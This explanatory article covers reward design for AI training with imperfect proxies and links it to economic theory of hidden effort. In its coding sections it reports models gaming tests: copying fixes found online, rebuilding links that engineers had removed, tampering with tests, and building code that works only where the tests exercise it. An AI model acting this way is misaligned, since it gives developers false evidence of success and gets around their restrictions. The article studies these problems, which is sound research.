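# Designing rewards for AI training when the measure is imperfect and effort is hidden

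## Proxies, hidden effort and how AI training uses reward

Reward design means choosing how to score a machine-learning system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, developers let a system act, score what it does, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. AI companies use this method in the later stages of training language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The true reward is what a developer actually values in an answer. No program can measure it in full, so training maximises a proxy reward, a score that approximates it. The developer also tends to see only the finished result, not the work behind it. Economists call the similar problem that employers face hidden action, or moral hazard.

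### A coding model and its tests

Both difficulties occur together in programming. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes how it builds training tasks for its coding models. The team takes a bug fix from a public software project, restores the project to its state before the fix, and asks the model to fix the bug. Automated tests then run on the model's code, and the reward depends only on whether they pass.

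Passing the tests is only part of what a programmer wants from a repair. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half of the passing ones, even after an adjustment for their strictness (they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had merged). Some patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model dated from late 2025, so the figure is better evidence of what the tests missed than of what the models could do.

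A passing result also doesn't show how the model solved the task. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks, the Qwen Team ran a monitor over the full record of each attempt by its Qwen-Turbo model. The monitor looks for actions such as searching for the original fix online. Without any correction for shortcuts in training, 36.49% of attempts passed without triggering the monitor, and another 41.35% passed but triggered it. A flag is evidence of suspicious access to information, though some flagged attempts may have solved the problem anyway. The plain pass rate of about 78% counts both groups together. Such shortcuts are also hard to block. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that engineers had already removed the links from the training projects to their online copies, but late in training the agents began to rebuild those links or download the project history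 with other commands.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. They told the models to prioritize the instructions over the tests and counted every pass as a shortcut. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, drawn from large software projects, and 2.9% of another, drawn from short self-contained problems. These rates do not carry over to ordinary work, because they come from 2025 models on tasks that can be passed only with a shortcut.

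### The training loop

The thing under training is a policy: the rule, here a language model, that maps a situation to an output. A language model writes by drawing each next token (a word or a piece of one) from a probability distribution, so one prompt can yield many different responses, and training shifts the probabilities. A common recipe is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses for its training. In outline:

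1. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A scorer gives each response a number.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each number and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely, and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

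The loop then repeats with the changed policy. Suppose two of six attempts to fix a bug pass. The average reward is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.41 and each failure gets −0.71. If all six pass, every advantage is zero and the reward does not change the policy, even if one attempt was a neat one-line repair and another copied the answer from the web.

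The advantage applies to a whole attempt, including habits that the scorer did not check, which can help the developer. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model that, before training, tested only the form of a programming construct that its code already handled, so it missed a second form that the instructions required. Training used a grader that the model could not see. In attempts where the model tested the stated requirements, it caught more of its own errors and scored higher, so the update reinforced the testing along with the repair.

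The training loop can also reinforce shortcuts that succeed more often than average. *The Verification Horizon* reports that, in training data already hardened against known leaks, attempts that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the tests passed only 47.29% of the time. Training would therefore tend to strengthen retrieval and weaken tampering, although both are illegitimate. Retrieval appeared in only 4.32% of attempts and its correlation with success was weak (0.054), but a training run repeats the comparison many thousands of times.

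### Reward models, verifiable rewards and rubrics

The scorer in the loop can be one of three things. One is a reward model, a neural network that developers train on judgements. Human raters or another AI system choose between two responses, and the network learns to score the chosen one higher. In the usual statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how likely raters are to choose the higher-scoring response, so with a gap of 1 they should choose it about 73% of the time. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that this reduces many context-dependent values to one number. If raters regularly approved of an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, using it then becomes an easy way to raise the score.

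A verifiable reward comes from a program that runs unit tests or compares an answer with a known solution. The program uses few resources and scores the same answer the same way every time, but it covers only what someone could write as an automatic check.

A rubric reward comes from a list of criteria, which a judge model checks one by one. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use a weighted sum, which adds up the weights of the criteria a response meets and divides by the total of the positive weights. Negative weights mark faults. For example, a rubric for medical answers might give +5 for naming the warning sign, +3 for plain language and −4 for a wrong dose. A response that names the sign in dense jargon and gets the dose wrong would earn (5 − 4)/(5 + 3), or 0.125. Real rubrics are longer. The Qwen Team's lists for web pages average 25.9 items,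 of which 37.7% concern function and 13.3% visual appearance. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* treats a verifiable reward as the special case in which a program can check every item.

*The Verification Horizon* describes a weakness in each of the three methods. Tests scale well and resist manipulation, but they check only a small part of what the user intends. Judge models check more of it, but a model learns to exploit them as it grows stronger in training. Review by human experts is faithful and robust, but far too slow for a training loop that scores thousands of responses.

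### The reference policy and KL divergence

Developers often keep a frozen copy of the policy from before reward training, the reference policy, and measure how far the trained one has drifted from it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For each possible output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

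KL(new ‖ reference) = Σ p_new · ln(p_new / p_ref)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outcomes, and the reference policy repairs the bug honestly 90% of the time and copies the fix 10% of the time. If training leaves these probabilities unchanged, the divergence is 0. If training moves them to 50% each, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51. At 10% honest and 90% copied, it is about 1.76.

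Training can subtract this quantity from the reward, multiplied by a coefficient β, so that the policy maximises expected reward − β × KL. The best policy under that objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If an honest repair in the example earns 0.4 on average, because it sometimes fails, and a copied fix earns 1, the best policy copies 17% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.1. The penalty therefore controls how far the policy pursues the proxy, but it would restrain a genuine improvement of the same size equally. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found that the divergence rose in parallel for models that exploited a loophole and models that did not, so it did not help to tell them apart.

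A divergence budget serves the same purpose as a KL penalty, but it sets a fixed cap on divergence instead of penalizing it. Neither is required. Plesner and colleagues, for instance, trained with no effective KL penalty.

### How a proxy departs from the true reward

Misspecification here means any difference between the proxy and the true reward. (Wang, Tian and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a failure to rank outputs correctly.) The difference can arise in three ways, which call for different remedies.

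The score may omit a quality that matters. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to repair programs with the unit test as its only reward. The pass rate on new tasks rose from 36.5% to 55.1%, but edit precision, roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed, fell from 35.8% to 30.0%. When asked to fix programs that were already correct, the model left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards. Zhan and colleagues summarise this as learning to edit more, which is true of the training tasks, but on the new tasks the average edit shrank slightly, from 15.3 lines to 13.8. The omission seems to be the cause of the lower precision, because the same starting model reached 64.9% precision at practically the same pass rate when the reward included a term for precise edits.

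A score may include a quality but give it the wrong weight. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of raters who struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but false one. A reward model trained on their choices gives user satisfaction more weight, relative to accuracy, than the developer would. The paper's model predicts that an AI trained on this reward will flatter users. Length is also given the wrong weight when longer answers score higher but the developer would have preferred short ones.

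A measure may track the true reward at first, then stop doing so as training optimizes for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge model supplied the reward, while a panel of three stronger judges scored the same responses against the same rubrics. The reward kept rising as the panel's score levelled off. Since the rubrics were the same, the gap came from the weak judge's verdicts and not from the rubrics. The Qwen Team saw a similar problem in web design, where models scored by a judge that read source code and screenshots wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores.

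A developer can check a reward for omitted qualities and wrong weights by reading it before training starts. A scorer that fails when a policy is optimized against it is harder to catch, because it may look accurate on every output from the old policy and show errors only after training has changed the policy. Experiments that use a known scorer in place of the true reward have measured the extent of this problem.

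### What effort means for a model

Effort means time and exertion for a human worker, but it can mean at least three things for a language model. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

Effort can mean how the model divides a limited capacity among the qualities of its output. Wang and Huang give the agent a fixed amount of resources to divide among these qualities, with diminishing returns on each. Formatting takes few resources and factual accuracy takes many. They claim only that the model behaves as if it divided resources this way, and nobody can tell from a transcript what the division was.

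Effort can also mean how much reasoning actually went into an answer. Many models write out a chain of reasoning first, but its length doesn't show how much was used, since a long chain may include reasoning the answer didn't depend on. The method in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* cuts the chain off at successive points and estimates the reward the model would get by answering from each. If the model could already get the reward near the start, it didn't need most of the later text.

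The remaining sense concerns ability that the model has but does not use. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a web table as a reusable software library. In six runs without access to the tests, both agents delivered genuine but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of 222 tests. In the eleven runs where an agent ran the tests as it worked, it passed 221 or 222. Yet in seven of those eleven, at least one of four central functions worked only in the demonstration page that the tests exercised, and the library's own version was unused or missing; one run contained no library. Four runs with Claude Opus 4.7 combined a full score with a working library, so that agent could do both. No run with GPT-5.5 did, so it is unclear whether that agent neglected an ability or lacked one. The study tested finished products and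 does not establish whether their training caused the habit.

### Where the comparison with a worker stops

*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) sets out the economic model of hidden effort. An agent picks an action that has a cost to him. The principal sees only an outcome that depends partly on chance, so the payment can depend only on that outcome. The agent chooses the action with the largest expected payment minus cost. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen expect hidden effort to be a problem with AI agents too.

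A language model earns no wage and has no literal distaste for work. In GRPO, doubling every reward changes nothing, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, whereas doubling a bonus may well change what a worker does. The "cost" of effort therefore has to mean how hard a behavior is to reach through training, which depends partly on how rare the behavior is. A careful repair that the policy produces once in a hundred attempts appears in about 15% of groups of sixteen, while a shortcut that it produces once in ten appears in about 81%, so training has far more chances to reinforce the shortcut even if both earn the same reward. Effort is also less hidden than the term suggests, because a developer can record every command an agent issues, which few employers could do with staff. Much of the effort is hidden only because the developer scores the result alone, though the computation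 inside the network is harder to inspect.

How much these differences matter is partly an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Economic theory derives good payment rules from assumptions about cost and self-interest that a trained network may not satisfy. Formal work on AI starts from an optimiser and a flawed score and proves what follows, in some cases with a worst-case guarantee, but a proof cannot show that real training meets its conditions. Some experiments use a known scorer, called the gold reward, as a stand-in for the true reward. Researchers can then measure the loss exactly, but only relative to the stand-in. Training runs with rubrics or several reward signals use more realistic tasks, but researchers have to judge the outcome by other imperfect measures. Researchers who measure effort infer it from behaviour, such as how early an answer becomes available,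 and can mistake an easy problem for a shortcut. Reports on production systems cover the models people actually use, but they often lack a comparison run and rely on the developer's own account.

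## Economic theory of paying for work that cannot be observed

Economists developed the theory of hidden action for arrangements such as insurance and employment, in which the effort of one person, the agent, affects the money of another, the principal. Its main results rest on different assumptions about how much the principal can see and how much she knows about the agent's options.

### When an extra signal is worth using

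In the hidden-action model of Holmstrom (1979), *Moral hazard and observability*, the principal can see an outcome x, which has a money value, but not the agent's effort a. She promises him a payment s(x). He gains U(s) from the money and loses V(a) from the effort. She chooses the payment rule that serves her best, given that he must expect to gain enough to accept the job and will choose his own effort.

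If the principal could see the agent's effort, she would demand the right amount and pay a flat wage for it. Hidden effort would do no harm if the agent were indifferent to risk, because she could sell him the whole project for a fixed price and let him keep the proceeds. It becomes a problem when the agent dislikes risk, because pay that depends on the outcome motivates him but also exposes him to luck, and he wants compensation for that.

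For a principal who is herself indifferent to risk, the best payment rule satisfies

1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x, a) / f(x, a)

Here f is the probability density of outcome x at effort a, and f_a is the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. The ratio is positive for outcomes that effort makes more likely. The constant λ sets the general level of pay, and μ sets the strength of the incentive. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so pay is above the flat wage after outcomes that suggest effort and below it after outcomes that suggest idleness.

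In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort equals the average time before a machine breaks down. If the principal can see his effort, he supplies 1 unit of effort for a flat payment of 1/4. If she cannot, the best contract pays him (1/4 + x/2)² when the machine runs for time x, which is only 1/16 if it fails at once. He then supplies half a unit, so the machine lasts half as long on average.

Suppose the repairman looks after only some of the components, and the principal can also see which one failed. The best contract now pays him more, for the same running time, if the failed component was outside his control. Holmstrom showed that, in general, an additional signal y is worth using if and only if it carries information about effort that x does not. The signal is worthless exactly when the joint density factors as f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a), so that effort has no influence on y once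 x is known. Any other signal can make both parties better off, however noisy it is, because adjusting pay very slightly in response to it improves the incentive while adding almost no risk. The principal can also collect the signal only after bad outcomes, or at random.

A record of a coding model's commands is an informative signal because it can distinguish an honest repair from a copied fix when both pass the tests. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that Holmstrom's result is widely regarded as the most robust in the field. It also mentions researchers who have judged chief executives' pay by checking whether the contracts ignore informative signals.

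The result assumes that the signal is free, and it doesn't give the size of the benefit. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb found that the gains from a more precise signal can fall towards zero as the incentive problem weakens. Holmstrom also warns that an informative signal may not help if the principal has restricted herself in advance to a simple class of contracts, such as linear ones. A rubric with fixed weights is such a restriction, so adding an informative criterion to it will not necessarily improve training. The repairman also makes only one choice. An agent who can improve the signal without doing the work can put effort into a second activity, which requires a different model.

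### Two tasks, one of them unmeasured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills the tests covered.

In the model, a teacher puts effort t1 into basic skills and t2 into higher-order thinking, at a private cost C(t1, t2). The school gains B(t1, t2). The test score equals t1 plus random noise with variance σ², and nothing measures t2. The teacher receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per point of test score, and r is how much he dislikes risk. Subscripts mark rates of change. B1 is the benefit of a little more t1, C11 is how fast the marginal cost of t1 rises with t1, and C12 is how fast the marginal cost of one task rises with effort on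 the other. C12 is positive when the tasks compete for the same attention.

The teacher raises each effort until its marginal cost equals what it earns him, so C1 = α and C2 = 0. He can still put effort into higher-order thinking when C2 = 0, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people willingly do some work without a bonus, until more of it becomes a burden.

Now raise α slightly. To keep C2 at zero, each extra unit of t1 has to come with a change in t2 of −C12/C22. Once t2 has adjusted, the marginal cost of t1 rises at the rate K = C11 − C12²/C22, so t1 grows by 1/K for each unit of bonus. The school and the teacher together gain B − C − ½rσ²α², where the last term is the cost to the teacher of bearing the noise in the scores. The small increase in α changes this total by

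(B1 − B2·C12/C22 − α)/K − rσ²α

and setting that to zero gives the best bonus:

α = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the value of more basic-skills teaching minus the value of the higher-order teaching that it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus further because the scores are noisy. With B1 = C11 = C22 = 1 and rσ² = 0.5, the formula gives these values:

| Relation between the tasks | C12 | B2 | Best bonus |
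|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Competing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Competing, unmeasured task worthless | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Competing, unmeasured task worth twice as much | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 1 | 1.09 |

Competition between the tasks cuts the bonus from 0.67 to 0.36. The bonus would be 0.73 if the unmeasured task had no value, so the noise does not explain the cut. When teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, the school should reward test scores more strongly than it would if it cared only about the scores.

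If B2 rises above 2 in this example, the formula gives a negative bonus, and the school would want to pay for lower scores. Teachers can usually lower scores without any effort, so the best available bonus is zero. This holds even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

A zero bonus is also best when the two tasks are perfect substitutes, meaning that the agent cares only about his total effort. He then puts all of it into whichever task pays more. To get effort on both, the principal must pay the same rate for each, and that rate must be zero because an unmeasured task cannot be rewarded.

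Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and commercial construction contracts often include one. Suppose the job is worthless to the homeowner without some care and attention to detail, which cannot be measured. On a fixed price, the contractor is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he can follow the homeowner's wishes. Any bonus for speed would lead him to put all of those hours into speed, so a fixed price is best even if he is indifferent to risk. Commercial buyers can specify and inspect quality, so a deadline bonus does less damage.

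The paper also discusses fast-food chains. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest. Franchisees also own the long-term value of the business, so a strong incentive to sell today doesn't lead them to neglect it. These observations fit the model, but other researchers had already made them for other purposes, so they are weaker evidence than a prediction tested after the model was developed.

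Pay is only one way to direct effort in this model. The principal can encourage a task by removing the rewards for competing tasks or by forbidding them. She can also split the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his career as a move from models of pay for performance alone to models in which firms combine pay with other instruments. AI developers also use such instruments. For example, Qwen's engineers removed the links to online copies of their training projects, which restricted what their AI model could do instead of changing its reward.

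### Measures that are precise but distorted

Noise affects the teacher's bonus, but even a noiseless measure can direct effort badly. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective. These contracts generally do not produce the best effort, even from a risk-neutral agent, and the loss depends on how the measure relates to the objective. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's summary, the agent divides his effort wrongly between circumstances that the principal cannot tell apart.

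Suppose a mechanic sees faulty cars and sound cars equally often. Each unit of his effort is worth 1 on a faulty car and 0.2 on a sound one, but the garage measures it as 1 on both and credits him accordingly. Effort t on a car costs him t²/2. If the garage pays the full credit, he puts 1 unit into every car, which creates an average value of 0.6 at a cost of 0.5, for a surplus of 0.1. If it pays 60% of the credit, he puts in 0.6 units, and the surplus rises to 0.18, the highest possible at any rate. If the measure matched the true value, he would put 1 unit into faulty cars and 0.2 into sound ones, for a surplus of 0.26.

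A weaker bonus therefore limits the harm from a distorted measure, but no bonus rate can remove it, because the mechanic still works equally hard on both kinds of car. To recover the remaining 0.08, the garage has to change what it measures. This loss depends on whether extra effort raises both the measure and the objective in each circumstance the agent meets, so the overall correlation between the two is a poor guide to it.

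### Guarantees against unknown actions

In all these models the principal knows every action the agent could take but cannot see which one he picked. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, dropped the assumption that she knows every action. His principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, suspects that there are others, and has no probabilities for them. She judges each contract by the worst expected result it could give, whatever the other actions turn out to be. Both parties care only about expected money, and the payment to the agent can never be negative.

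Suppose she knows of one action, which has an expected output of 100 and costs the agent 25, and she offers him half of the output. The known action would earn him 50 − 25 = 25. He will switch to an unknown action only if it earns him at least as much, so his expected payment is at least 25 whichever action he takes. She keeps a dollar for every dollar she pays him, so her expected profit is also at least 25. In the worst case, he takes an unknown action that costs him nothing and yields 50 on average. He still earns 25, and her expected profit falls from 50 to 25.

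For a general share α, expected output E[y] and cost c, the same steps give

guaranteed profit = ((1 − α)/α) × (α·E[y] − c)

The guarantee is largest when the share is √(c/E[y]), and it then equals (√E[y] − √c)². In the example, the best share is 50%, which guarantees 25. A share of one third or three quarters would guarantee only 16.7. The best share is smaller when the known action costs less. *Robust Incentives for Effort* (Carroll, 2013) uses an action with output 90 and cost 10, for which a one-third share guarantees 40.

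Carroll's main theorem is that no other contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. To see how a threshold contract can fail, suppose the known action always yields 100, and the principal pays 50 whenever output reaches 80. The agent again earns 25 from the known action. An unknown, costless action that yields 80 half the time and nothing otherwise also earns him 25, but leaves the principal with an average of 15.

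The proof starts with a contract of any shape, plotted as payment against output. One point on the plot, an average over outcomes, gives the principal her worst case. The proof replaces the contract with a straight line that passes through this point and lies on or above the whole contract. The line pays the agent at least as much at every output, so what he can earn from the known actions does not fall. Her profit along the line is also a fixed multiple of his payment plus a constant, so her guarantee does not fall either. If the line includes a fixed payment at zero output, removing it saves her money without changing what he does.

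Several conditions limit the theorem. If the principal knew every action, the best contract would usually not be linear. With two actions, for example, she would pay only for the output that most strongly indicated the costlier one. If payments could be negative, she could sell the agent the project. Carroll also says that the model does not suit cases where the agent might gain a lot privately from bad actions, such as stealing the output. He extends the result to several measures, whose best combination is again a weighted sum plus a constant, but one of those measures must be the output itself.

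Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) later changed this conclusion in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* by letting the principal draw a contract at random before she offers it. In the example above, shares of 40% and 60% guarantee her only 22.5 and 23.3 on their own, less than the 25 from a 50% share, but a coin toss between them guarantees about 29. The guarantee rises because no single unknown action is the worst case for both shares. The worst action for the 60% share is costless and yields 58.3, but it leaves the principal with 35 if the coin gives the agent 40%. The worst action for the 40% share yields 37.5, but an agent with a 60% share would reject it in favour of the known action.

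Kambhampati and colleagues prove that the gain from randomising can be arbitrarily large and that the best random scheme draws from a continuous range of shares. Each contract the agent sees is still linear. This gain disappears if the worst-case set of actions can depend on the result of the draw. They also cite models by Antic, Rosenthal and others in which even the best non-random contract is not linear, so the case for linear contracts depends on what the principal is unsure about.

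### Applying the results to a trained model

Carroll's contract pays the agent a share of the true output, which the principal can see, but a developer sees only a proxy. Suppose she rewards half of the proxy score in the example above, so the agent again has a known action worth 25 to him. He must still receive at least 25, so the proxy score will be at least 50. But the true reward could be zero, because the last step of the argument, in which the principal keeps the rest of the output, no longer applies. To restore the guarantee, the developer would need a lower bound on the true reward at each proxy score. No useful bound exists when, for example, a program's tests check little of what the user wants.

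The size of the share also stops mattering when training only maximizes reward, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. In Carroll's model, the share matters because the principal pays it and the agent's cost of effort doesn't depend on it. In AI training, the developer doesn't pay for rewards, and the policy has no comparable cost unless training includes one, such as the KL penalty. With that penalty, halving the reward has the same effect on which policy is best as doubling the coefficient β.

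Randomising the reward has a related problem. Kambhampati and colleagues note that a risk-neutral agent who must act before the contract is drawn at random has the same incentives as one given the average contract. The same applies to a policy that cannot tell which version of the reward will score its answer, so switching at random between two scorers amounts, on average, to training on a blend of their scores.

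More of the multitask analysis carries over to AI training. Training averages over many attempts and is not risk-averse in the economist's sense, so the noise term in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula has no clear counterpart. Without that term, the best bonus in the example is 1 when the task stands alone and 0.5 when it competes with the unmeasured task. The reduction for value lost on the unmeasured task still applies, but it has to take another form when there is only one reward signal, because halving the only reward changes nothing. The nearest equivalent is a stronger KL penalty or a shorter training run.

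Teachers willingly do some work they are not paid for, and the rough equivalent in a model is what it already does well before reward training. Zhan and colleagues' repair model lost edit precision, as the multitask model predicts when tasks compete, but one experiment is not enough to establish that competition for limited capacity caused the loss. Other researchers have since formally applied the multitask model to reward models.

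### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers generally regard such contracts as impossible to write, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that complete rewards are impossible for much the same reasons. Nobody can foresee every situation, and working out and writing down the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some things that matter cannot go into a contract because no court could verify them. Similarly, some goals cannot go into an AI's reward because no existing method can turn them into a usable one. People also leave contracts incomplete on purpose when they expect to learn more and renegotiate, as developers may when they plan to revise a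 reward later.

The paper concludes that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating each gap as a mistake to correct. It draws on Holmstrom and Milgrom to argue that a self-driving car may need weaker rewards for speed than the designer could give, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers can have an effect. Sometimes the designer should not reward an easily measured outcome at all.

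Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a worker arrives with interests of his own, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle the two should have the same goal. They argue that a conflict still appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer values. The system may then earn a high reward at the designer's expense, even if it has no long-term plans and cannot resist correction.

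Human contracts work despite their gaps because much of their content comes from outside the document. The paper illustrates this with a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It was trained in an empty room, but in use there is a vase in its path. The reward includes no penalty for breaking it, so the robot knocks it over. A person with the same written contract would walk around the vase. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or gain a bad reputation, and she might feel guilty. Courts and custom supply an implied term that careless breakage counts against her. Both parties can accept a contract with so many gaps because they know this when they agree on the job.

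A penalty for broken vases would not solve the problem, because the right action depends on circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, though those people may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that designers could write a community's norms into a system. They conjecture that a robust solution would have the system consult outside sources of norms, as people do when their contract doesn't cover a situation.

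Their robot had no information about vases, whereas a language model is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, much of which describes how people expect each other to behave. This probably fills some of the gaps but not all of them, since the models in *ImpossibleBench* often exploited the tests against explicit instructions. A worker who did that would face consequences beyond the terms of the contract, but a policy in training is shaped only by what the scorer counts, unless the developer also penalises drift from its earlier behaviour.

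The theory can rule out some remedies before anyone trains a model. In the mechanic's example, no bonus rate makes up for a measure that treats useful and useless work alike, and the same will be true of any training algorithm that actually maximises such a reward. The theory can also predict the direction of an effect. Rewarding one quality more strongly should reduce an unmeasured quality that competes with it, and improve one that becomes easier alongside it. But the theory can't be used to determine whether, for example, accuracy and readability compete or support each other in a particular network. The answer depends on C12 in the formula, which for a trained model has to summarise how changes to shared parameters affect both qualities. Nobody can read C12 off the network in advance, and it may change during training. The models also assume that the agent finds his best response, while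 a training run may stop well short of it, or never come across the action that a worst-case analysis is meant to guard against.

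## Formal results on one reward for tasks with many qualities

Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher neglects the skills that a test leaves out, though he still teaches them a little. AI researchers have studied how bad such neglect can become when a system optimises an incomplete reward for a long time. The loss can grow without limit in some of their models, and in others it almost disappears as the number of qualities in the task grows. The results differ mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about resources and about how the system would behave without the reward.

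### A reward that covers only some attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values. A resource limit makes some combinations impossible, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a reward that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the robot changes the world step by step to raise that reward as far as the resource limit allows.

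One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. In a simulation of this example, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. It ends below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the reward includes.

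If the process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor, because otherwise the robot could lower one of them a little further and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. The harm depends on how low the floor is and on how the person values the trade.

Suppose two attributes, x and y, share a resource, so x + y cannot exceed 0. Each contributes 1 − e^(−value) to utility, so each further increase in an attribute adds less utility, and each further decrease removes more. The world starts at x = −1 and y = 1, and the reward is x alone.

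| x | y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.09 |
| 2 | −2 | −5.52 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |

The robot improves the world until x and y are equal, then makes it worse. If the floor for y is 0, it stops at the best possible state, but if the floor is −3, utility ends at −18.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that for any level of utility, there is a floor low enough that full optimisation ends below that level. The loss is therefore unlimited only if the floor can be arbitrarily low.

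The theorem also requires a condition on trade-offs. The combinations that are both possible and at least as good as any given level must form a compact set, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The condition would fail if utility were x + y, because the robot could move resources from y to x forever without changing the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for every incomplete reward to be this harmful.

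They also give an easier test, using what they call an attribute's sensitivity: the utility from a little more of the attribute, divided by the resources this uses. The condition holds if each attribute contributes separately to utility and to resource use, its resource use never shrinks towards zero, and its sensitivity falls steadily to zero as the attribute grows. In the example, the sensitivity of x is e^(−x), so x passes the test.

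### Holding attributes fixed, or revising the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. One is to make the robot leave every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. If the reward also values the mentioned attributes correctly, any gain in reward is an equal gain in utility. But this restriction rules out useful trades as well as harmful ones. In the example, y would stay at 1 and x could never rise, because the two already use up the resource. They also concede that it is hard to stop a robot from affecting a large set of unmentioned attributes.

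The other change is for the person to watch the robot and revise its reward at regular intervals. This is not enough on its own, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the person's only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only to free resources for a rewarded one. The person then rewards the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, lets the robot make a small change, and checks the sensitivities again.

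In the example, x starts with a sensitivity of 2.72 and y with 0.37, so she rewards x. When both reach 0, their sensitivities are equal, and she stops the robot at the best state. With more attributes, the guarantee holds only until the J + 1 most sensitive ones are equally sensitive, which may be well short of the best state. With the two changes combined, the process converges to the best state, provided the reward covers only the most and the least sensitive attributes, the robot holds everything else fixed, and the person keeps updating the pair.

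The nearest equivalent for a language model would be a series of short training runs, each with a new reward. The developer would still have to judge how much every quality currently matters, including those she cannot score. She would also have to notice the changes before they went too far.

### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Ruling out every such pair is a stricter standard than requiring a good final outcome, because it means that raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, whatever path training takes.

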